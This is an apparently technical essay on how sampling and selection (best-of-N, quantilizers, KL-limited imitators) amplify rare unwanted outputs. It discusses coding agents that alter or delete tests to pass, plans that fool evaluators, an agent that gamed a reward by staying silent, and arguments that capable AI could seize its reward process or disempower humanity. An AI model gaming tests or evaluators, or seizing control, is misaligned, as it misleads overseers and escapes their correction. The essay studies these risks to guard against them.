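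Brown and colleagues found that pass@k often rises smoothly as k grows over several orders of magnitude, and that a power law roughly fits the curve. This is odd because, for any one problem with success rate $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the power law by the spread of success rates across problems. For example, a model might solve three problems with probabilities of one in ten, one in a thousand and one in 100,000 per attempt.

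| Samples per problem | First problem | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chance of solving a given problem rises from near zero to near one over a fairly narrow range of sample sizes. The average across problems climbs steadily because different problems reach this transition at different sample sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law at large $k$ only if enough problems have single-attempt success rates close to zero, and that the shape of this tail determines the exponent. They then tested Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and found the exponential behaviour on each problem.

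The same reasoning applies to unwanted behaviour. If its base rate varies widely from task to task, each large increase in the number of samples should produce it on tasks where it had not appeared before.

Newer models show the same rise at smaller sample sizes. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported sixteen runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A single run solved 27% of the problems on average, and at least one of the sixteen runs solved 49%. Successive doublings of the number of runs added 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 percentage points. A simple extrapolation suggested that further runs would add about 6 more points, but such extrapolation is risky because it depends on problems that no run has yet solved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*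 reports that ten extra runs of a later model together solved 38% of the problems in the hardest tier. One of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before.

Training can raise a model's score both with one attempt and with several. *CHIMERA* (2026) trained a model on synthetic reasoning problems and tested it on HLE, a collection of expert-level exam questions. The model's score rose from 7.3% to 9.0% with one attempt and from 19.5% to 24.0% with eight. But *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) notes that training for reasoning often raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k.

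A system can have a high pass@k and still return the wrong answer. Brown and colleagues saw Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k on MATH rise from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of answers chosen by majority vote or a reward model rose by at most 0.9 points, from 40.5% to 41.4%. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found a similar gap when models had to locate the right place to click on a screen. At least one of eight samples was right 5 to 11 points more often than the single greedy answer, but the right location often appeared only once or twice among the eight, and selection rules based on agreement missed it. A rare harmful candidate would be just as unlikely to win a majority vote, but an evaluator that favours it could still select it.

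### Samples that resemble each other

Independent samples can still be nearly identical. If a model gives 99% of its probability to one way of fixing a bug, a thousand samples will contain only about ten that try anything else. The formulas above remain correct, since $p$ already reflects this concentration, but the number of samples overstates how many ideas the search has tried. PlanSearch, a method for generating code, addresses this by having the model write different ideas in plain language before turning them into programs. Each program then comes from a different context, so the ceiling changes from $N$ times the original base rate to the sum of the base rates in the new contexts, which may be higher.

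Averages over many tasks should be interpreted with more care, because the rate can vary between tasks. Suppose a coding agent alters the tests in 1% of its runs. If the rate is 1% on every task, 300 samples per task will produce an altered test on 95% of tasks. If the agent always alters the tests on one task in a hundred and never on the others, 300 samples per task will produce one on only 1% of tasks. The upper bound $Np$ holds in both cases, but in the second the true figure is far below it.

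Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$ between the results of two samples on the same task, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. For estimating an average, $N$ correlated samples are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this never exceeds $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.1$, a thousand samples are worth about ten. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use an effective number of samples to work out when a system that must choose one answer should stop sampling. Past that point, they argue, more samples mostly make it surer of a confident mistake.

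### When best-of-N must succeed and when it must fail

So far $p$ has been the probability of something unwanted. The theory of coverage uses the same inequalities for outputs that we do want. It compares the proposer with some better policy $\pi^*$, such as an expert programmer, and asks how rare that policy's outputs are under the proposer. (Brown and colleagues use "coverage" to mean pass@k, which is a different quantity.) Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define

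$$\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, p) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid c)}{p(y \mid c)} \ge M\right],$$

also averaged over contexts. This is the share of the expert's outputs that the proposer produces at least $M$ times less often than the expert does. Despite the name, a low value means good coverage.

Suppose the evaluator is perfect and scores outputs between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues prove that if $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half and $N$ is at least $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$, then the average score of best-of-N is at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ below the expert's. For example, if 5% of an expert's repairs are at least 100 times rarer under the proposer, then 922 samples are enough to bring the average score within 0.06 of the expert's.

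They also prove a converse. For any proposer, any expert and any $N$ of at least 2, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short of the expert by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. The task rewards only expert outputs that are at least $2N$ times rarer under the proposer. If the expert produces one of these with probability $s$, the proposer does so with probability at most $s/(2N)$, so by the ceiling, $N$ draws find one with probability at most $s/2$. The inequality that limits harmful outputs therefore also limits useful ones. However, this task is built to be difficult, and on a real task the proposer may have its own solutions that are quite unlike the expert's.

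Chen and colleagues also compared coverage with KL divergence in small models trained to find paths through graphs. KL divergence from the training data improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. At large $N$, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. A model's average fit to its data therefore doesn't determine what a large search over its outputs will find.

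With an imperfect evaluator, more samples can make things worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse a reward model whose average squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ on the proposer's ordinary samples. They measure coverage by a number $C$, the average of $\pi^*(y)/p(y)$ over the better policy's outputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most

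$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

As the number of samples increases, the first term shrinks because a good candidate is more likely to appear, but the second term grows. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the loss is about that large.

Suppose the reward model overrates a set of outputs that has a combined probability of $1/N$. The set is so rare that it barely affects the average error $\varepsilon$, so the overrating can be as large as $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. But $N$ samples will include one of these outputs 63% of the time, and it may then be selected. With an average error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a hundred samples can include an output overrated by 0.1. With 10,000 samples, the overrating can reach 1, which gives a worthless output the maximum score. Huang and colleagues saw this effect on school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with $N$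 and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising.

They prove that any algorithm that works by sampling and scoring can lose at least about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on some problem. Their own algorithm matches this bound up to a constant. It doesn't get worse with more samples, because it limits how far it raises any output's probability, and that limit doesn't depend on the number of samples.

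### Quantilizers

An older proposal is designed entirely around that limit. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, suggested replacing agents that choose the best available action with what she called quantilizers. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, such as one weighted by how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

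If the distribution is $D$, then the actions in the top fraction have a total probability of $q$, and rescaling them multiplies each by $1/q$. No action can therefore have a probability above $D(a)/q$. Now let each action have some hidden cost $h(a) \ge 0$ that the utility function leaves out. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h].$$

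A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the original distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more expected utility under the same limit on density ratios.

One can easily approximate a quantilizer with a language model by drawing $N$ samples, scoring them, and choosing one at random from the best $qN$. If each sample is harmful with probability at most $p$, then on average at most $Np$ samples are harmful. Even if the evaluator puts all of them among the best $qN$, the chance of choosing one is at most $Np/qN = p/q$, which doesn't depend on $N$. With a base rate of one in a million and a million samples, an evaluator that always ranks harmful outputs highest makes best-of-N return one 63% of the time. Choosing at random from the top thousand reduces this to 0.1%.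 The drawback is that the system usually doesn't return the candidate with the highest score.

The quantilizer bound protects only against behaviour that is already rare. If a coding agent alters the tests in 2% of its runs, choosing from the top 1% ($q = 0.01$) allows a rate of 100%, and an evaluator that checks only whether the tests pass could raise the rate much of the way to that limit. Keeping the rate below 10% would require a $q$ of at least 0.2, and choosing from the top 20% is barely a search. MIRI also acknowledged that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The factor $1/q$ applies to a single choice, and over $T$ choices the factors can multiply to $(1/q)^T$. The same problem arises when a search selects at every step.

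### Jermyn's objection

In the forum essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues that quantilizing gains little over sampling from the underlying model. The obvious way to get a trusted distribution is to train a model on human text and prompt it to act as a good person with a certain task. A single sample is then about as safe and as capable as a person. Lowering $q$ makes the outputs more capable by making them less typical of the trusted distribution. If the task is in biology, for example, the model may imitate a better biologist than any now alive, whose work could also do more damage. It might even imitate a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Ten bits of selection also takes about a thousand samples.

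One reply was that quantilizers were meant to be safer than an agent that maximises utility outright, not to make generative models safer, and were meant for cases where the distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. On that comparison, Jermyn's trade-off is not a defect, because a maximiser is already at its dangerous end. The same commenter expected the trade-off to matter less than the possibility that the distribution was unsafe from the start. This seems right for language models, given how often coding agents have altered tests without any search.

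The force of the objection depends on how rare good plans are relative to harmful ones. To find a useful plan of probability $p_u$ with 95% confidence, best-of-N needs about $3/p_u$ samples. To keep the chance of a harmful result below 1% however the evaluator chooses, it can draw at most $0.01/p_h$ samples, where $p_h$ is the base rate of harm. Both conditions can be met only if useful plans are at least about 300 times as common as harmful ones. An ordinary bug fix may well qualify, since a competent model might repair the bug in one run out of ten and do something destructive in one out of a million. A plan for a scientific breakthrough may be as rare as a catastrophic plan, in which case Jermyn is right that the search cannot find the breakthrough without risking catastrophe.

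Taylor's paper includes a variant called targeted impact, which requires the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a specified domain. This is supposed to bring more of the benefits of maximising without a proportional rise in harm. Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from, because the condition looked the same as an ordinary quantilizer's. Another commenter suggested training the model on its own outputs, so that its representation of a good biologist slowly improves. Jermyn was not very reassured, since gradual changes could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system.

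### The need for a bound on hidden costs

Another reply to Jermyn noted that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. Strictly, the inequality needs only a finite average hidden cost under $D$, but nobody can learn that average from samples if very rare actions dominate it. An action with a probability of one in a billion and a cost of a trillion adds 1,000 to the average, and a million samples would almost certainly miss it. If no action can cost more than $H$ and the base rate of harm is $p$, the quantilizer's expected cost from harmful actions is at most $pH/q$.

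Hidden benefits can break the guarantee too. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) allows an action's hidden value, the part the utility function misses, to be positive or negative, and assumes only that its average over human demonstrations isn't too low. Suppose people choose equally often between an action with a hidden value of plus a million and one with minus a million. The average is zero, so the demonstrations meet this assumption. If the utility function favours the second action, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ always takes it. Carey proves that when hidden value has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have a limit and hidden costs do not.

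The forum essay *When to use quantilization* suggests that an AI with a general, open-ended task is in the unlimited case, because its actions could have large good or bad effects far into the future. A narrow task might suit quantilization if doing somewhat better than a person is enough, the utility function or the demonstrations capture everything important, and the system doesn't make unseen benefits rarer.

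Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple video-game and robot-control tasks, using human demonstrations and a deliberately misleading reward. In all three, an agent trained to maximise that reward exploited it and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. Picking from the top 1% was clearly better than plain imitation in one task, in which a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task that satisfied the conditions of Taylor's theorem.

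## How the evaluator decides which improbable plans are chosen

A search can return a harmful plan most of the time even if the proposer hardly ever writes one. Suppose a task is so hard that almost every plan fails the evaluator's test. Each sample has a probability of $10^{-6}$ of being an acceptable plan that passes, and a probability of $10^{-5}$ of being a harmful plan that passes. The system draws samples until one passes and then carries out that plan. The plan is harmful with probability

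$$\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-5}+10^{-6}} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

If a search stops at the first plan that passes the evaluator, the probability that this plan is harmful depends on how common harmful passing plans are relative to acceptable ones. If harmful passing plans turn up once in a million samples and acceptable ones once in 100,000, the probability is 1/11, or about 9%. If the rates are swapped, it is 10/11, or about 91%. In both cases, the search takes about 91,000 samples on average, and harmful passing plans turn up at most once in 100,000 samples.

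Let $b$ be the probability that a sample is harmful and passes, and $g$ the probability that it is acceptable and passes. The search returns a harmful plan on draw $k$ if the first $k-1$ draws fail and the next is harmful and passes. Adding up over all $k$ gives

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} (1-b-g)^{k-1}\, b = \frac{b}{b+g}.$$

In effect, the evaluator sets the probability of every failing plan to zero and renormalises the rest, multiplying each by $1/(b+g)$ so that they add up to one. Truncation does the same to tokens, usually with a factor close to 1, but here the factor is about 91,000. Every passing plan gets the same factor, so a passing plan that was ten times as likely as another before the test is still ten times as likely after it.

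A cap on the number of samples makes harm rarer mainly by making the search fail. With 1,000 samples, the search in the first example returns a harmful plan about 1% of the time, in line with the ceiling $Np$, an acceptable plan 0.1% of the time, and nothing the rest of the time. But 91% of the plans it returns are still harmful, and if a user reruns the search until it returns a plan, the cap no longer limits the total number of samples.

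### Harder tasks and stricter tests

The ratio $b/g$ has two parts, which come from the proposer and the evaluator:

$$\frac{b}{g} = \frac{\Pr(\text{harmful})}{\Pr(\text{acceptable})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{harmful})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{acceptable})}.$$

The second part can change a lot while the base rate of harm stays fixed. Suppose a coding agent alters the tests in 1% of its samples, and those samples always pass. The other 99% honestly try to fix the bug and succeed less often when the bug is harder.

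| Honest attempts that pass | Samples needed on average | Chance that the first pass altered the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |
| None | 100 | 100% |

The impossible tasks that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents belong in the last row, since an agent can pass them only by cheating. Real tasks can come close to this case unnoticed, because an operator who sees only a passing result cannot tell how many honest attempts failed first.

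A stricter evaluator can bring the ratio back down. If an extra check rejects 99% of altered tests and no honest fixes, the 50% in the third row falls to 1%, and the 91% in the fourth falls to 9%. In the last row, where no acceptable plan exists, the agent needs about 10,000 samples instead of 100, and the plan it finally accepts still alters the tests. A search like this is safe only if it gives up without accepting a plan.

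### Accepting the first pass and maximising a score

Best-of-N with a pass-or-fail test behaves the same way if it breaks ties at random, because each passing candidate is equally likely to win. A numerical score can override the proposer's proportions. Suppose the proposer generates acceptable passing plans with probability 1 in 100 and harmful passing plans with probability 1 in 100,000, so acceptable plans are a thousand times as common. The table compares an evaluator that gives all passing plans the same score with one that scores the harmful plans highest.

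| Samples | Harmful result, equal scores | Harmful result, harmful plans score highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.995% |

In the last column, the search returns a harmful plan whenever it has drawn one, however many acceptable plans are also in the sample. An evaluator can easily rank harmful plans above acceptable ones by accident. If it gives coding agents extra credit for a test suite that runs quickly, an agent that skips the slow tests will outscore every agent that fixes the bug and runs them all.

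More samples can also help, if the evaluator ranks some acceptable plans above the harmful ones. Suppose each sample has a one in 10,000 chance of being a harmful plan and a one in a million chance of being a better-scoring acceptable plan. Best-of-100 returns a harmful plan about 1% of the time. Best-of-100,000 does so about 90% of the time, because it usually finds a harmful plan but no better-scoring acceptable one. With ten million samples, the chance of returning a harmful plan falls below 0.01%. Testing only best-of-100 would therefore give little sign of the danger at 100,000 samples.

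Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty falls between these two rules. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, the best policy under such a penalty is the original distribution reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions. An output a thousand times rarer than another becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. A strong penalty mostly preserves the proposer's proportions, while under a very weak one the output with the highest reward gets most of the probability.

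### Are most successful plans dangerous?

Nobody can measure $b$ and $g$ for the most ambitious plans, so people have argued about their ratio from general considerations. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all those someone could write in a formal language, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). Bensinger claims that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone.

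Bensinger argues that achieving such a hard goal usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. This holds for almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. People use resources, and they could become a threat by building a rival AI. Bensinger concludes, without assuming that anything hates people, that the danger comes from the task itself and that the "vast majority" of successful plans, though not all, are dangerous.

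This is renormalisation applied to a proposer much like the random typist, which also favours short plans because each extra token makes a plan 100,000 times less likely. Weighting by length can also count against plans that seize resources. If a plan needs 20 extra bits to describe how it will do so, it starts out a million times less likely than the same plan without them, and higher odds of success would have to make up for that. The claim is more plausible if the shortest successful plans are general-purpose search programs, which could find that resources are useful without the extra description.

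The argument needs a second claim to connect random plans to real AI. Bensinger argues that current machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans resemble random ones more than those of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a good approximation. He reasons that people trust plans because the ones they know are weak or come from human brains, while AI plans do not come from them and will not stay weak.

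Quintin Pope, who studies how neural networks learn, disputed this connection in the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Any process that generates plans can be described as random sampling under some prior (a distribution that says which plans are likely before anyone checks whether they succeed), so calling the sampling random is no evidence either way about the danger. Pope argued that supporting the conclusion requires describing the prior that AI training produces and how it differs from the one that human learning produces. He saw no reason to think that weighting plans by their length in an existing formal language described neural networks well, or better than it described people.

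Another commenter asked whether the difference between the two priors was enough, since an arbitrary prior unlike ours would probably not produce the kinds of plans we make. Pope answered that people's priors differ too, yet people are not all in hopeless conflict. People whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated have brains quite different from everyone else's, but they do not end up with alien values.

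Alex Turner, whose doctoral work was on instrumental convergence, makes a similar objection in a later essay, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He argues that any claim about what most successful plans are like presupposes a distribution over plans. "Psychology" here means anything that affects how an AI picks its next action. The world determines what Turner calls the alignment tax, which is how much a planner reduces its chance of success by keeping to safe plans. Whether the planner accepts this reduction depends on how it chooses.

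The size of the gap in success rate between the best harmful plan and the best safe plan affects some planners much more than others. Suppose the harmful plan would succeed 91% of the time and the safe plan 90%. A planner that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will choose the harmful one. A planner that samples plans from a language model and keeps those that succeed will favour the harmful plan by a factor of only 91/90, so if the model writes the safe plan a thousand times as often, the search will nearly always return the safe plan.

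One commenter on the essay defended counting plans as a first approximation, using the example of a door sliding shut between two containers of gas. The gas will not end up almost entirely on one side, and the commenter thought it a good explanation that very few arrangements of the molecules are like that, even though a device that tracked the molecules and moved the door very quickly could in principle produce one. The commenter took no firm view on whether AI was a similar case, but thought the mere possibility of a safer distribution was not enough to show that it wasn't. Turner replied that, whatever is true of most programs, the problem lies in how we generate a distribution over programs, not in the set of programs itself.

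The gas analogy suits the random typist better than a language model. Training makes an ordinary bug fix more likely by hundreds of orders of magnitude, which is more like operating the device than shutting the door blindly. This shows that counting plans is a poor guide to a language model's probabilities, but not that the model favours acceptable plans among those that would achieve something no person has achieved. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI would disempower humanity. Showing that resources help with most goals would not establish how much of the probability of success comes from plans that take those resources from people.

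### Priors learned from human text

Another commenter suggested that Bensinger restate the argument in terms of two distributions. In this version, people sample plans from a distribution with many peculiar features that come from human biology and culture. Large neural networks lack those features, so their distribution will differ from any person's far more than two people's differ from each other. Instrumental convergence then gives a reason to expect disaster.

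This version no longer depends on formal languages or plan length, but it does depend on the networks lacking the human features. Pope answered that training on human text gives networks human-like tendencies, at least to some extent. Another commenter went much further, calling language models distillations of human thought that learn much the same internal representations as the brain's language areas and also pick up human biases. That commenter did not think this made the models safe, since people are often a danger to one another, but did think it gave developers a good deal of control through their choice of training data.

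The objection was that the same argument would apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which could learn from the same text and predict it perfectly, yet represent the world quite unlike a person. Even if its model of the world contained detailed models of people, those models would not necessarily produce its plans. Bensinger had similarly argued that an AI could predict people without thinking as they do, just as a program can predict clouds accurately without being like a cloud.

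The defender of human-like models conceded that two ideal agents could share exactly the same model of the world but pursue different rewards, and so make different plans and perhaps try to kill each other. Similarly, two search systems with the same proposer but different evaluators could choose different plans, so a human-like proposer does not guarantee a human-like choice among its proposals.

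The commenter who proposed the restatement put the burden of proof on anyone who expects things to go well, but granted that training on human text gave some reason for hope. Placing the burden there may be sensible when deciding whether to run a dangerous system, but it isn't evidence about the ratio $b/g$. Pope expected a careful review to find evidence on both sides, with a small or moderate advantage for the view that brains and artificial networks learn in similar ways, and unclear implications for safety.

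The pessimistic case for a given system requires showing that, among the plans the system proposes and its evaluator accepts, harmful plans have more probability than acceptable ones. The number of harmful plans is irrelevant, as is their share under some other prior. The optimistic case requires more than evidence that the model's typical plans look human, because success at a very hard task may select plans that are far from typical. Suppose the model writes acceptable plans a million times as often as harmful ones. If one in a billion acceptable plans succeeds and one in a hundred harmful plans does, the first success will be harmful about 91% of the time.

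Neither side estimated those success rates. One could measure them on tasks that have both honest and dishonest solutions, and see how their ratio changes as the honest solution gets harder. Extending the trend to feats like whole-brain emulation would still be a guess.

### Agents that look for an evaluator's mistakes

In essays from 2022, partly written with Garrett Baker, Turner argued against building agents that aim only to find plans that an evaluator (Turner's word is "grader") rates highly. Suppose a developer wants diamonds and trains one system to propose plans and another to estimate how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the first system is built only to get high estimates, a plan that makes the second system overestimate can score as well as a plan that makes diamonds. It may score much higher, because physics limits the number of diamonds but not the size of a mistaken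 estimate.

Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy comes to care about working hard, and in the other he cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. Both boys study at first, but the second gradually learns how his mother's judgement goes wrong. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve time near the gym. If he becomes clever enough, he may find a meaningless scrawl on a blackboard that makes his model of his mother return a rating of ten million, when the usual rating is eight or nine.

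The evaluator's task gets harder as the number of plans grows. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ plans to choose from. If it picks the highest-rated of all these plans, the evaluator must not greatly overestimate any of them. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against a proposer of similar intelligence.

Turner explicitly excludes the case of picking the best of a few ideas. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and chooses the one that sounds most fun is not trying to fool their own sense of fun. Best-of-N is closer to this case because the proposer writes its candidates without knowing their scores, but it still favours overrated plans. If all plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's average overrating grows slowly,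 from 1.5 points among 10 candidates to 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million. The larger risk is a rare plan with an enormous error. Blind sampling may take a very long time to reach such a plan, while an agent that understands the evaluator can construct it directly.

As an alternative, Turner suggests a planner that never considers most plans. People usually think of only a few options, and they put more effort into deciding what to think about next than into comparing finished plans. A planner that can reflect on its own methods would predict that an exhaustive search will turn up plans it overrates. Since its goal is diamonds, not high estimates, it would avoid that part of the search.

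A critic accepted that restricting the search this way was better than searching everything but doubted that it was enough. The critic argued that people also plan this way and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. To match the abilities of a whole society, an AI would have to do about as much searching as a society does, and would run into dangerous thoughts about as often. Suppose a fraction $d$ of plans would fool the planner. If $d$ is one in a million, a person who considers three plans is almost perfectly safe, but a system that considers ten million will almost certainly encounter at least one that fools it.

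In reply, Turner gave more weight to the density of dangerous thoughts than before, but noted that in most of the human cases other people had been deliberately spreading the idea, so a planner that tries to avoid such plans will encounter fewer of them than one that looks for them. That is surely right, but it only lowers $d$. The critic also worried that $d$ could be higher in unfamiliar domains, where a very capable system would do much of its work, and nobody has measured it there.

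### What an imitator cannot rule out

The paper by Cohen and colleagues also deals with unfamiliar situations. Its imitator gives real probability to actions that the trusted people it imitates would never take. The main theorem shows how small the penalty can be for an optimiser that exploits this. The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how those people behave. A hypothesis that takes $\ell$ bits to write as a program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and it gains weight when it predicts the people's actions better than the others do. The imitator's probabilities are the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

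Take any hypothesis that has predicted well so far. Now build a second that agrees with it until some event $E$ happens for the first time, and from then on follows a policy $\pi^*$ that earns nearly the maximum reward. Until $E$ happens, both hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data can count against the second. Its only disadvantage is its extra length, $\Delta$ bits. The same construction works for every hypothesis, so once $E$ happens, the imitator gives any sequence of actions $a$ a probability of

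$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi^*(a).$$

The density ratio between the high-reward policy and the imitator is therefore at most $2^{\Delta}$, and the KL divergence is at most $\Delta$ bits, however long the policy runs. All of this divergence comes from the switch. The length $\Delta$ covers descriptions of the reward function and the event, a number that sets the target reward, and a small constant.

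For example, suppose an agent has learned from programmers who never delete a failing test, and it meets its first project with more than a million files. Its data fit "these people never delete tests" and "these people never delete tests in projects with up to a million files" equally well. If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the imitator would give about a millionth of its probability to the policy of doing whatever makes the tests pass. An optimiser with a KL budget of 20 bits could then follow that policy all the time. It could also imitate the programmers perfectly until it met such a project, and use its whole budget there.

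More training data helps very little. As the data grows, some simple events stop being new, so the simplest event still to come takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, reaching step one trillion is unprecedented but takes only a few words to describe. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

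Under strong assumptions, the theorem establishes that a trusted demonstrator and a small KL divergence from its imitator are not enough to exclude the high-reward policy. It assumes an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and a real language model may generalise from its data quite differently. The optimiser must also be capable enough to find the policy. The theorem does not show that such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that from other work, on the grounds that a capable agent could secure the most reward by seizing control of the process that provides it.

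Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an optimiser has to stay within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted policy, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the imitation of that policy is perfect. A finite KL divergence at least rules out every action to which the imitator gives zero probability, but a cautious imitator rules out very few.

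### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, played the student and was also the base policy. A second model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

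With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. Mixtral gave the first few silences a low probability, so they used up much of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent could continue while using almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, it also moved toward silence but could not keep it up as reliably.

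Restricting a proposer to outputs that have a combined probability of $P$ gives it a KL divergence of exactly $\ln(1/P)$ nats from the base model. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the proposer always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly said nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within its limit relative to Mixtral but exceeded that limit relative to the human writing that Mixtral imitates.

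Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained Mixtral the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget the same, the divergence per token fell, but the agents did not become more like Mixtral. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore allow a complete change of behaviour over a long conversation.

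The result supports part of the theory. The agent found a simple pattern that the imitator could not rule out, and had to depart from the imitator's likely behavior only once, to switch to it. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. It was also small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. A teacher's silence is far from a catastrophe, and the researchers say that both the model and the training were too weak to show the failure they predict.

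### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that it doesn't assign probability to behaviour merely because it cannot rule that behaviour out. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do. In this invented example, three hypotheses assign different probabilities to a programmer's next action.

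| Action | First hypothesis | Second | Third | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Read a file | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delete the test | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.3 |

If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people, and the imitator gives zero probability to anything they would never do. This would restore the stronger reading of the reassuring argument, that the system cannot propose an unacceptable action if the people never take one.

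To keep this guarantee, the system may often have to wait for a person, although the theory shows that requests for help become rare over time. It could also miss good plans that no person would make. Nobody knows how to build a practical version. The researchers suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might leave out the hypothesis that matters.

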